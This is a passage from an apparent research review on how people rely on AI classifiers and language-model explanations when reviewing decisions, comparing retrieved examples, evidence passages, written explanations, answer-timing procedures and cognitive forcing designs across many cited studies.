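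No group saw the classifier's answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether matching neighbours were worse than none. By design, matching sets also appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so a match gave the experts no clue about whether the classifier was right. In ordinary use, right answers will probably have matching neighbours more often than wrong ones, so the experts may have been following a rule that works outside the experiment.

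### Neighbours can change a person's own judgement

Retrieved cases can affect people even when they don't see the classifier's answer. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, showed 149 people 60 images and asked whether each was about baseball and whether a classifier would label it as baseball. After answering, participants learned the classifier's label. In the second and third sets of 20 images, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours, without labels.

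The first question was very easy. People who never saw neighbours answered it correctly about 98% of the time throughout. The other group's accuracy started at 98.9%, then fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. For two of the images, only 73% and 56% of this group answered correctly, compared with 99% of the people who saw the images without neighbours.

Glasgow and colleagues suggest that participants had started to see the images the way the classifier labelled them. The researchers had chosen images whose neighbours often belonged to the other category, so the effect would probably be weaker in ordinary use. Participants were also trying to predict the classifier's output on the same screen, and some may have let one question influence the other.

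Seeing the neighbours improved people's predictions of the classifier's output. In the last set, people who saw them predicted it correctly for 14.3 of 20 images on average, compared with 12.8 for those who didn't. Anyone who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14.

Hiding the classifier's answer in a review tool doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will decide independently. If the archive search returns two messages about stiff lids and short handles, the reviewer may see the hot handle as one more inconvenience, even without knowing what the classifier decided.

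### Clinicians with similar images

Doctors who look for skin cancer are an obvious group to test because they often compare a patient's lesion with earlier cases. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries for *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each person diagnosed images by choosing from seven conditions, first alone and then with one kind of support.

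Showing people the classifier's probability for each condition raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Accuracy did not improve when they instead saw the four most similar images that the same classifier found for each of the seven conditions, with their known diagnoses. People took 16.5 seconds on average with the retrieved images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images as the test went on.

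The same team then tested faulty support with 155 people by changing the classifier's output to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median result was a gain of 9.5% with normal support and a loss of 6.3% with faulty support. Faulty support affected people at every level of experience. This test used only the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether similar images would have protected anyone.

A smaller trial had a very different result. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested retrieval on one experienced dermatologist and eight residents at a hospital in Zurich. Each diagnosed 100 images from the same seven conditions. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees and shown with the six nearest labelled images.

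Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The clinicians corrected 224 of their earlier mistakes and changed only 20 right diagnoses to wrong ones. They missed 14 of 64 melanomas, the most dangerous of the seven conditions, down from 21, and their false alarms for melanoma fell from 171 to 81. Their confidence rose more for correct diagnoses (from 3.35 to 4.03 on a five-point scale) than for wrong ones (from 2.72 to 2.90).

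The trial had no group that diagnosed the images twice without support, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. A simpler explanation for most of it is that clinicians followed the most common label among the six retrieved images, which was right about 89% of the time. Seven of the nine clinicians scored lower than they would have by copying that label every time.

The two trials may disagree because they selected images differently. Gassner and colleagues retrieved the six nearest images whatever their diagnosis, so a display with five harmless moles and one melanoma in effect favoured a diagnosis of "mole". This made the display much like the answer of a good classifier. Tschandl and colleagues retrieved four images for every condition, so doctors could not infer a diagnosis from the number of images and had to compare up to 28 pictures themselves. The size of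 the display and the use of phones in the larger trial may also have mattered.

If the retrieved images work as a vote, they should mislead people when the vote is wrong. The Zurich clinicians abandoned 20 correct diagnoses, 12 of them for the label favoured by the retrieved images. The vote was wrong on roughly one image in ten, but Gassner and colleagues don't separately report the clinicians' accuracy on those images, which a hospital would need to judge the risk.

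The broader medical literature is of limited help here. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review, cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which algorithmic support helped clinicians catch more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, with the largest gains among non-dermatologists. Those results don't isolate the effect of retrieved images or show what happens when the algorithm is wrong.

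### Why the results conflict

Chen and colleagues disagree with Casolin and colleagues partly because they made different comparisons, and both results could be true of the same display. Chen and colleagues found that examples were better than highlighting when the classifier was wrong. Casolin and colleagues found that neighbours were worse than the classifier's answer alone, at least when they combined two groups, and found no reliable difference between neighbours and highlighting.

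The studies also look more alike when measured in the same way. Based on the published counts, participants in the income and biography experiment had an RSR of 63% with examples, meaning they gave up 14 of 38 correct decisions. Labelled examples did little to protect people's correct decisions unless they could see that the classifier had misclassified both neighbours. Participants kept 13 of 15 correct decisions when it had, but only 11 of 23 when it hadn't.

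The following table compares what people could see in the three experiments with the most detailed results on wrong answers.

| | True labels shown | Classifier's predictions on neighbours shown | Result when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Better than highlighting, about the same as no help |
| Casolin and colleagues | No | No | More correct decisions lost than with the answer alone |
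| Morrison and colleagues | No | No | Experts lost more correct decisions when all neighbours matched |

Another experiment fits the idea that the classifier's record matters. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared several kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. It found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than highlighting did. As Chen and colleagues point out, the display included only examples that the classifier had got right, one from the class it had predicted and one from a different class. Participants therefore never saw the classifier fail on a similar case, and the examples may not always have been very similar to the new case.

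According to Casolin and colleagues, Humer and colleagues found in 2022 that examples helped people identify wrong answers in an image task, while highlighting had no significant effect. This agrees with the more favourable results and shows that examples can help with images too.

The way the researchers chose their cases also matters. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of right and wrong answers but did not otherwise control which neighbours appeared, so errors on the neighbours could indicate an error on the new case. Casolin and colleagues chose photographs whose neighbours nearly always matched the classifier's answer, and Morrison and colleagues used equal numbers of matching and mismatching sets. In both bird experiments, the neighbours gave people little or no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. These studies are useful for understanding how people respond to supportive neighbours,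 but they may underestimate how much an ordinary display would help.

Expertise could affect the results in either direction. In the income and biography experiment, the five participants who scored lowest on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. Chen and colleagues argue that people with little knowledge of a subject can still notice that the classifier was wrong on two similar cases. They can do this only if the display shows the labels. In the bird experiments, participants had to recognise the neighbours' species before they could notice a mismatch, which may be why Casolin and colleagues found differences in reliance only among people already good at the task.

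The tasks differ as well. Most adults know something about jobs and incomes, and a biography can contain a phrase that makes the answer clear once an example draws attention to it. Two similar warblers may differ only in a detail that an untrained person doesn't know to look for. Chen and colleagues found that participants learned new clues more often from biographies than from income profiles, which is encouraging for messages and other text. But only 13 participants did the biography task, and each saw only three wrong answers with examples.

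Thinking aloud may also have helped. Both Chen and colleagues and Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that people who have to explain their decisions probably read the examples more carefully than they would at work. Participants thought aloud with both examples and highlighting, so this can't by itself explain why examples did better. But comparing cases takes more effort than glancing at coloured words, so examples may have benefited more from the extra attention. Reviewers who aren't asked to explain their decisions may soon stop consulting the examples, as the dermatologists did when they stopped opening the retrieved images.

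The content of the display is the best supported of these explanations, because the classifier's record made such a large difference within a single experiment. However, none of these experiments changed only the content of the display, for example by showing two groups the same neighbours and telling only one group which ones the classifier had got wrong. So far, the evidence for an advantage from showing the classifier's past errors comes mainly from 23 cases.

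## Evidence passages compared with written explanations

Reviewers using evidence passages don't have to compare two cases, as they do with labelled examples, but they still have to find the decisive sentence and read it correctly. A written explanation seems to save that work. In the kettle case, the explanation takes a few seconds to read, while the line about handles may be somewhere in a forty-page safety manual. But when the classifier is a language model, the same model usually writes the explanation, so a wrong answer tends to come with an argument for it.

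### Five displays for the same claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared the two kinds of support using a 2023 version of ChatGPT. They chose 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose writers used Wikipedia to invent claims that would fool other people. Half the claims were true, and checking any of them required at least two Wikipedia sentences. Eighty people judged 20 claims each as true or false, with 16 people assigned to each of these displays:

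- **No help:** only the claim.
- **Passages:** the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that an embedding search ranked closest to the claim.
- **Explanation:** ChatGPT's answer and a short paragraph of reasons. ChatGPT had the same ten paragraphs as input.
- **Passages and explanation:** both of the above, with citations linking the explanation to the paragraphs.
- **Arguments for both sides:** one paragraph from ChatGPT on why the claim is true and another on why it is false.

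ChatGPT's answer was right for 156 of the claims and wrong for 44. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

| Display | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with the explanation. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation. A company that looked only at these averages would choose the explanation, and its reviewers would probably do worse than people with no help when the classifier was wrong.

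People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a difference. Those who accepted a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic.

People who saw both the passages and the explanation took the longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim. The published figures imply that they were right about 77% of the time, the highest average of the five groups. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than the group that saw only the passages.

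Each group made only about 70 decisions on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. The gap between 49% with no help and 54% with passages is well within chance, as is the gap between 35% with the explanation alone and 43% with passages added. The 21-point advantage of two-sided arguments over the ordinary explanation is statistically significant.

### Whether the passages or the hidden answer helped

The group that saw only the passages was more accurate than the explanation group when ChatGPT was wrong. This could be because they had the evidence or because they never saw ChatGPT's answer. No group saw the passages with just ChatGPT's "true" or "false", so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

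Compared with no help, the passages added 18 points on claims that ChatGPT got right but only 5 on claims that it got wrong, where a reviewer would need help most. The second set may have been harder, since people with no help also did worse on it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to answer eight factual questions each. Every question had two possible answers, such as whether or not more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For every question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a ChatGPT-generated explanation, some with links to three web pages, and some with both.

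| Shown with Theta's answer | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources raised accuracy on both right and wrong answers, so evidence can help even when the reviewer sees the classifier's answer. But adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit on wrong answers, where accuracy fell from 31.8% to 23.1%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when Si and colleagues added an explanation to their passages, although that step also revealed ChatGPT's answer.

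People did badly on Theta's errors under every display, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. The wrong answers also seem to have sounded more plausible than the right ones, since people who saw only the answer accepted 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. The sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links might have had no effect, or might have made wrong answers look better supported.

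More recent models have not changed the basic effect of explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not improve the rate of correct overrides. The photographs and specifications were already on the screen, so the explanations added an argument but no new information about the car.

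### Why complete evidence was not enough

Failed searches did not cause most of ChatGPT's errors in the fact-checking experiment. The ten retrieved paragraphs contained all the necessary sentences for 163 of the 200 claims (81.5%). ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those 163 claims and wrong on about 32. It was right on 67.6% of the other 37 and wrong on about 12. So about 32 of its 44 wrong answers (73%) were on claims with complete evidence.

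This is a higher share than in most of the studies that broke down retrieval errors, and it should have given people a good chance of spotting the mistakes. Yet those who read the passages judged only 54% of these claims correctly. By the earlier formula for expected accuracy, if they were right half the time on the 12 claims with incomplete evidence, they were right only a little over 55% of the time on the 32 with complete evidence. Even if they got all 12 wrong, their accuracy on the 32 was only about 74%.

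One likely reason is the amount of text. The paragraphs averaged 188 words, so participants had to search nearly 1,900 words for two or more sentences. Only the first paragraph appeared in full, and participants had to click to expand the others. The screen highlighted the claim's main words wherever they appeared, but the highlighting didn't show how two sentences fit together.

Some people also drew the wrong conclusion from what they read. One participant, who saw both the passages and the explanation, marked as true the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, despite finding only a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven. ChatGPT had correctly answered that the evidence did not support the claim. When participants who saw both got a claim wrong and ChatGPT got it right, 38.1% of their comments showed a misreading of the evidence, and another 28.6% mentioned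 insufficient evidence.

Reading more evidence can also make people more confident without making them right. Si and colleagues found that people with passages were more confident in their wrong decisions than people with only ChatGPT's explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised average confidence on Theta's wrong answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though people still accepted more than two thirds of those answers. A company can't assume that a confident reviewer has checked the answer successfully.

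### Getting reviewers to open the evidence

A link to a source helps only if the reviewer follows it or treats its presence or absence as a clue. Kim and colleagues found that people clicked on at least one source in about a quarter of the cases that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked at all. On Theta's wrong answers, the results were:

| Sources | People right when Theta was wrong |
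|---|---|
| None provided | 19.5% |
| Provided, but not opened | 24.2% |
| At least one opened | 37.0% |

The people who clicked may have been more careful or already doubtful, so the table doesn't show how much everyone else would gain from clicking. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question, but they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

In an earlier part of the same study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One had to work out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant first accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The error was easy to fix once the participant had the correct board size, because only one number in the argument was wrong.

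People opened the evidence much more often when it was part of the screen than when it was behind a link. The tasks also differed, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Warren and colleagues, whose experiment also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, asked 208 people to assess AI verdicts on eight claims each, and 64% opened both evidence documents every time. Written explanations seemed to reduce reading here too. Of the people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

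How Warren and colleagues phrased the task may also have mattered. In a trial run, they asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. The first three participants often concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI's output, so they changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim. A company that wants an independent check might prefer the original true-or-false question with no time limit.

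In the main experiment, people used 73.4% of the right predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They used 35.5% of the wrong predictions when there was no written explanation, 39.5% when an explanation justified the verdict, and 32.1% when it described the sources of the AI's uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. The explanations quoted the evidence and described how it affected the verdict or the AI's certainty, which may have made their mistakes easier to notice than in ordinary persuasive prose. But every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance.

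The more often people reported using the evidence, the less they trusted the AI (correlation −0.29). This correlation concerns trust, not how often people accepted wrong predictions, so it doesn't show that reading the evidence protected them from wrong answers. Distrust may also have led people to use the evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Choosing "do more research" doesn't count as a correct override either, because the person may not have known the right verdict.

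### Citations that lead to the relevant detail

A more precise citation can reduce the searching. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing claims about website visits. When someone points at a number in a chatbot's answer, a small panel shows the steps and intermediate results that produced it.

In one example, a chatbot reported that 31.30% of mobile users in South Africa left an online shop between adding an item to the cart and starting to check out. It wasn't clear whether this was a share of all those users or only of those who had added an item. The panel shows that 67.3% of all the users added an item and 36% began to check out, so the 31.3% is the difference between these two shares. A manager who read it as the drop-off among people who had added an item would greatly underestimate that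 drop-off, which was about 47%.

When the chatbot calculates a figure, the panel records the steps that led to it. The reader can check the calculation, so this kind of citation is closer to an evidence passage than to a written explanation. It also avoids the problem of a source that was added afterwards and had nothing to do with the answer.

Law and colleagues tested the citations in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, where every claim was correct, people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, which included deliberate errors, people rated the incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation.

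Citations therefore moved people's opinions in the right direction for both kinds of claim, which written explanations often fail to do. However, participants rated how accurate the claims seemed and did not make final decisions. Someone can lower a rating from "very accurate" to "fairly accurate" and still accept a wrong number. The claims were also about calculations, where the panel can show exactly what a number counts. A safety rule or a news report may leave more room for interpretation.

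### What gives a wrong answer away

People who saw only ChatGPT's explanation had no other source to check it against, so most of the errors they caught were visible in the explanation itself. When ChatGPT was wrong and people still decided correctly, 40.7% of their comments mentioned a contradiction in its explanation.

One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It was worded in deliberately flowery language, with "submerged in soil" instead of "buried". ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York City. A participant noticed that these details supported the claim and marked it as true. Anyone who read the whole explanation carefully could have done the same without knowing anything about Hughes.

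When people also had the passages, they relied on contradictions much less. When they caught ChatGPT's errors, they cited information from the passages in 63.5% of their comments and mentioned a contradiction in 15.9%. The passages let them find errors in explanations that were consistent.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect of contradictions. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People were right 30.3% of the time with contradictory explanations and 16.7% with consistent ones. Even with a contradiction, they accepted about 70% of the wrong answers. The researchers did not create the contradictions or assign them at random,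 so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a review tool could search for such contradictions and highlight them. This would help only with explanations that contradict themselves. The explanation that the kettle customer describes an inconvenience and reports no injury, for example, contains no contradiction. More capable models probably contradict themselves less often than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which would give reviewers fewer such clues.

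Passages can also reveal when an explanation has taken words out of context. Warren and colleagues included the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One evidence document had a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation of the AI's uncertainty cited the full headline as evidence against the claim, but also cited a fragment of it as support because the wording matched. A reader who opens the document can see that the headline doesn't support the claim.

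### Arguments for both sides

A tool can show arguments for every answer instead of trying to detect a bad explanation. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue from the same passages both that a claim was true and that it was false. People then had to compare the two arguments and could not simply copy an overall verdict.

The arguments raised reviewers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right. Given how often ChatGPT was wrong, average accuracy across both cases would fall from about 76% to 69%. With the passages alone, accuracy was 54% when ChatGPT was wrong and 79% when it was right, so the arguments had no clear advantage over the text they drew on.

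The main weakness of written explanations is that a model can produce a convincing argument for a false claim. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins, when he actually ranked fifth. The argument for the claim included the wrong rank, the argument against it included the correct one, and both cited Wikipedia. A person who knew nothing about baseball had no good way to choose between them, and some chose wrongly. The Wikipedia sentence would have settled the question, but Si and colleagues did not test showing passages alongside two-sided arguments.

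In 41.8% of comments from this group, people based their decision on which argument seemed stronger. One person complained that the case for a claim was "trying too hard". Judging this way may often work, but it favors well-written arguments as well as well-supported ones.

In another 26.9% of comments, people noticed that both arguments led to the same answer. One claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for more than $100,000. It was false because there was more than one such sled, which both arguments acknowledged. ChatGPT had failed to make a convincing case for the wrong side, and this gave people a clue. A more capable model might argue the wrong side better and remove that clue.

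Agreement between two AI outputs does not always mean the AI is more likely to be right, though. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested a display that showed the overall verdict beside two separate verdicts, one based on a car's photographs and the other on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the two separate verdicts agreed or not.

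| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing two matching verdicts made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, while conflicting verdicts made almost no difference. All the verdicts came from the same model, so it could easily make the same mistake twice, much as a classifier and a search can share an error when they use the same embedding.

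If a model's attempt to argue against an answer ends up supporting it, the answer may well be right, but a repeated verdict from the same model may add very little evidence. A reviewer can't tell these two kinds of agreement apart unless the screen makes clear how the model produced each output. Two verdicts about the kettle message from one language model are also no substitute for the rule in the safety manual.

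### Wrong explanations for right answers

Most of these experiments test whether an explanation leads to the right decision on the current case. But a reviewer may also learn from the explanation and apply its reasoning to later cases, so a bad explanation could cause problems even when the classifier's answer is right.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs on their own, then 12 with one of four kinds of support, then another six on their own. The AI's answers were always right, but one group saw explanations that did not fit them. For example, an explanation could describe Art Deco features to justify the answer "Art Nouveau".

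| Support for the 12 photographs | Accuracy with support | Later accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI's answer and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

With support, people who saw wrong explanations did worse than people who saw correct ones, even though both groups had the same right answers available. Participants could check the explanation against a description of the three styles at any time, but Spitzer and colleagues do not report how often participants did so.

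The effect was weaker after the AI was removed. People who had seen wrong explanations were then 9 points less accurate than people who had seen correct ones, but the evidence for this difference was modest (*p* = 0.085 after correction for several comparisons). They were only 2 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's answers without explanations, which could easily be chance, and they did better than people who had received no support. The experiment therefore suggests that wrong explanations taught people less than correct ones, but not that they made people worse at the task.

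Wrong explanations may have had more effect on people's understanding. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. Participants who saw wrong explanations averaged 54.6%, a statistically significant drop from the 62.4% average of those who saw only answers. Those who saw correct explanations averaged 60.0%, which was not significantly different from the average for wrong explanations.

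For the kettle company, the risk would be a correct "safety hazard" label with a false reason, such as "the customer mentions a kettle, and all kettle complaints are safety hazards". A reviewer who accepted the label and remembered the reason might later misclassify a complaint about a stiff lid. Average accuracy on the first decision would not reveal this problem. The line from the safety manual would support the same label and give the reviewer a rule that also works for the next message.

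## When to show the classifier's answer and which cases to review

The effect of retrieved messages can depend on when the reviewer sees the classifier's answer. A reviewer who sees "ordinary complaint" before reading about the hot handle already has a label in mind when comparing examples. A company also has to decide which messages to send to reviewers, because it usually can't check every one.

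### Four procedures

| Procedure | What the reviewer does | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and examples together | Reads the message, the classifier's answer and the examples, then picks a label | Classifier errors that the examples seem to support |
| Decide first | Picks a label from the message alone, then sees the answer and examples and can change it | Errors that the reviewer and the classifier share |
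| Examples only | Reads the message and the examples, then picks a label without seeing the answer | The reviewer's own errors, including some that the classifier would have corrected |
| Answer on request | Reads the message and the examples, and clicks to see the answer if it seems useful | Confident errors by the reviewer, and classifier errors on cases where the reviewer is unsure |

Showing the case, the classifier's answer and the retrieved examples together is usually the fastest procedure, because the reviewer makes only one decision. It also gives the classifier's answer the most influence over how the reviewer reads the examples.

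Reviewers who decide before seeing the classifier's answer form an independent opinion, but people often abandon it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a choice, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Most participants also saw which details had influenced the prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

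People switched to the wrong answer 34% of the time when the AI contradicted a correct first choice (an RSR of 66%), and to the right answer 48% of the time when it contradicted a wrong one (a RAIR of 48%). Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the AI's own 73%.

People paid much less attention when the AI agreed with them. They spent about half as long on the final choice and rarely changed an answer the AI shared. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one explanation, in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and 87% of participants missed it. A reviewer who had already taken the hot handle for an ordinary complaint might never read the message about the burned palm if the classifier agreed.

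The final choice took 13.2 seconds on average, which would add about 3.7 hours of work per 1,000 cases.

Some tools save time by showing the classifier's answer only when it contradicts the reviewer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Their percentages give these results per 1,000 pairs:

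| | Answer shown at once | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers rejected (of 925) | 56 | 40 |
| Final decisions that repeat an AI error (of 75) | 21 | 28 |
| Correct final decisions | 923 | 932 |

The small difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But showing the answer only after a disagreement let through more of the AI's errors, and that difference was statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people who decided first had already made the same mistake on 26% of the pairs, so they saw no warning. They then switched to the AI's wrong answer on another 12%. Each participant saw only about three wrong answers under each procedure, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

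A review tool could reduce this problem by showing the retrieved examples before the reviewer's first decision, whether or not the classifier agrees. The burned palm message could then help the reviewer avoid an error that the classifier also makes. None of these experiments tested this design.

Reviewers who see only the retrieved examples can't copy the classifier's answer, but comparing the examples with the case takes time, as it did in the skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues. Reviewers also lose the benefit of the classifier's right answers, as did people who saw only the retrieved passages in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. A company could recover some of that benefit by comparing the reviewer's label with the classifier's afterwards and sending disagreements to a second reviewer, though this would miss cases where both made the same error.

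Showing the AI's answer only on request adds little time because people usually don't ask for it. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people choose when to see the answer, and they asked for it on 26.5% of the pairs. When the AI was right, people did better on pairs where they had asked than on pairs where the answer appeared automatically, and worse on pairs where they hadn't asked. When the AI was wrong, they did best on pairs where they hadn't asked. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer always appeared.

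People may ask for an AI's answer when they are unsure, and for supporting material when they doubt that answer. In a third experiment, the AI's answer was always visible, but participants had to ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 12.0% of the pairs the AI got right and 19.9% of those it got wrong, and after asking they agreed with the AI less often. A tool that hides labelled examples behind a button may therefore reach reviewers who already doubt the answer and miss those who have accepted a wrong one without question.

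### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, often unconsciously. If checking takes nearly as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the answer without checking it.

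Five studies with 731 people tested this account. In most of them, participants had to find which of four exits from a maze was correct. The AI suggested one, sometimes showing the path it had taken. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error.

- **Task difficulty:** highlighting the path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where finding the exit alone took the most work.
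- **Ease of checking:** a list of directions such as "left, up, right" was no better than the answer alone, although it described the same path.
- **Obvious errors:** when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward:** people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

A simple formula shows how these factors might combine in a review. Let *q* be the chance that the classifier is wrong, as the reviewer sees it, and *s* the chance that a check would reveal the error. Let *v* be the value to the reviewer of catching an error, measured in minutes of work. A check is then worthwhile if it takes less than

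*q* × *s* × *v* minutes.

If *q* is 10%, *s* is 50% and *v* is 20 minutes, the limit is one minute. A reviewer can read two short customer messages in that time, but can't search a forty-page safety manual. If the classifier improves and *q* falls to 2%, the limit drops to 12 seconds. Even reading the two messages may then not seem worthwhile, so improving the classifier can make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

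The value *v* is also the reviewer's rather than the company's. A missed burn hazard could cost the company a great deal, while a reviewer paid per message may lose nothing. Rewarding reviewers for catching errors could narrow this gap, as long as they don't also gain by rejecting correct answers.

Checking labelled examples takes longer when the texts are long, numerous or hard to compare. The company could shorten a long complaint to the sentences that determined its label, with the full text one click away. It could also show one example for each of the two most probable labels, instead of five for one label, and mark the words that match the new message. But a quicker check helps only if it can reveal the error. The complaint about the stiff kettle lid, for example, takes a few seconds to read but supports the wrong label.

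More material doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain an AI's prediction about income or reoffending by commenting on each of a case's seven or eight details, such as the person's education. Showing the comments all at once or one at a time did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's prediction alone.

Li and colleagues then built a program that chose which comments to show, using data on how earlier participants had reacted to them. It showed fewer but more informative comments than the other displays. With it, people made more accurate decisions and accepted fewer wrong predictions. The same approach might work for retrieved examples, but a company would first need records of how its reviewers responded to them.

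### Making reviewers slow down

A tool can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants had to either click to see the AI's suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Comparison groups worked without AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove:

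| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forced engagement more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. The share of right choices over all meals barely changed. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is little reason to choose the 30-second wait, which would add more than eight hours per 1,000 cases.

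Participants rated the forced designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least. Reviewers who have to use such a tool all day may look for ways around it, such as entering a random first answer to see the AI's suggestion sooner.

A milder approach is to leave part of the explanation for the person to work out. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. A review tool could similarly show a labelled example and ask the reviewer to mark what it has in common with the new case. For the stiff-lid message, the reviewer would find that the two share a kettle and a towel but not a hot handle.

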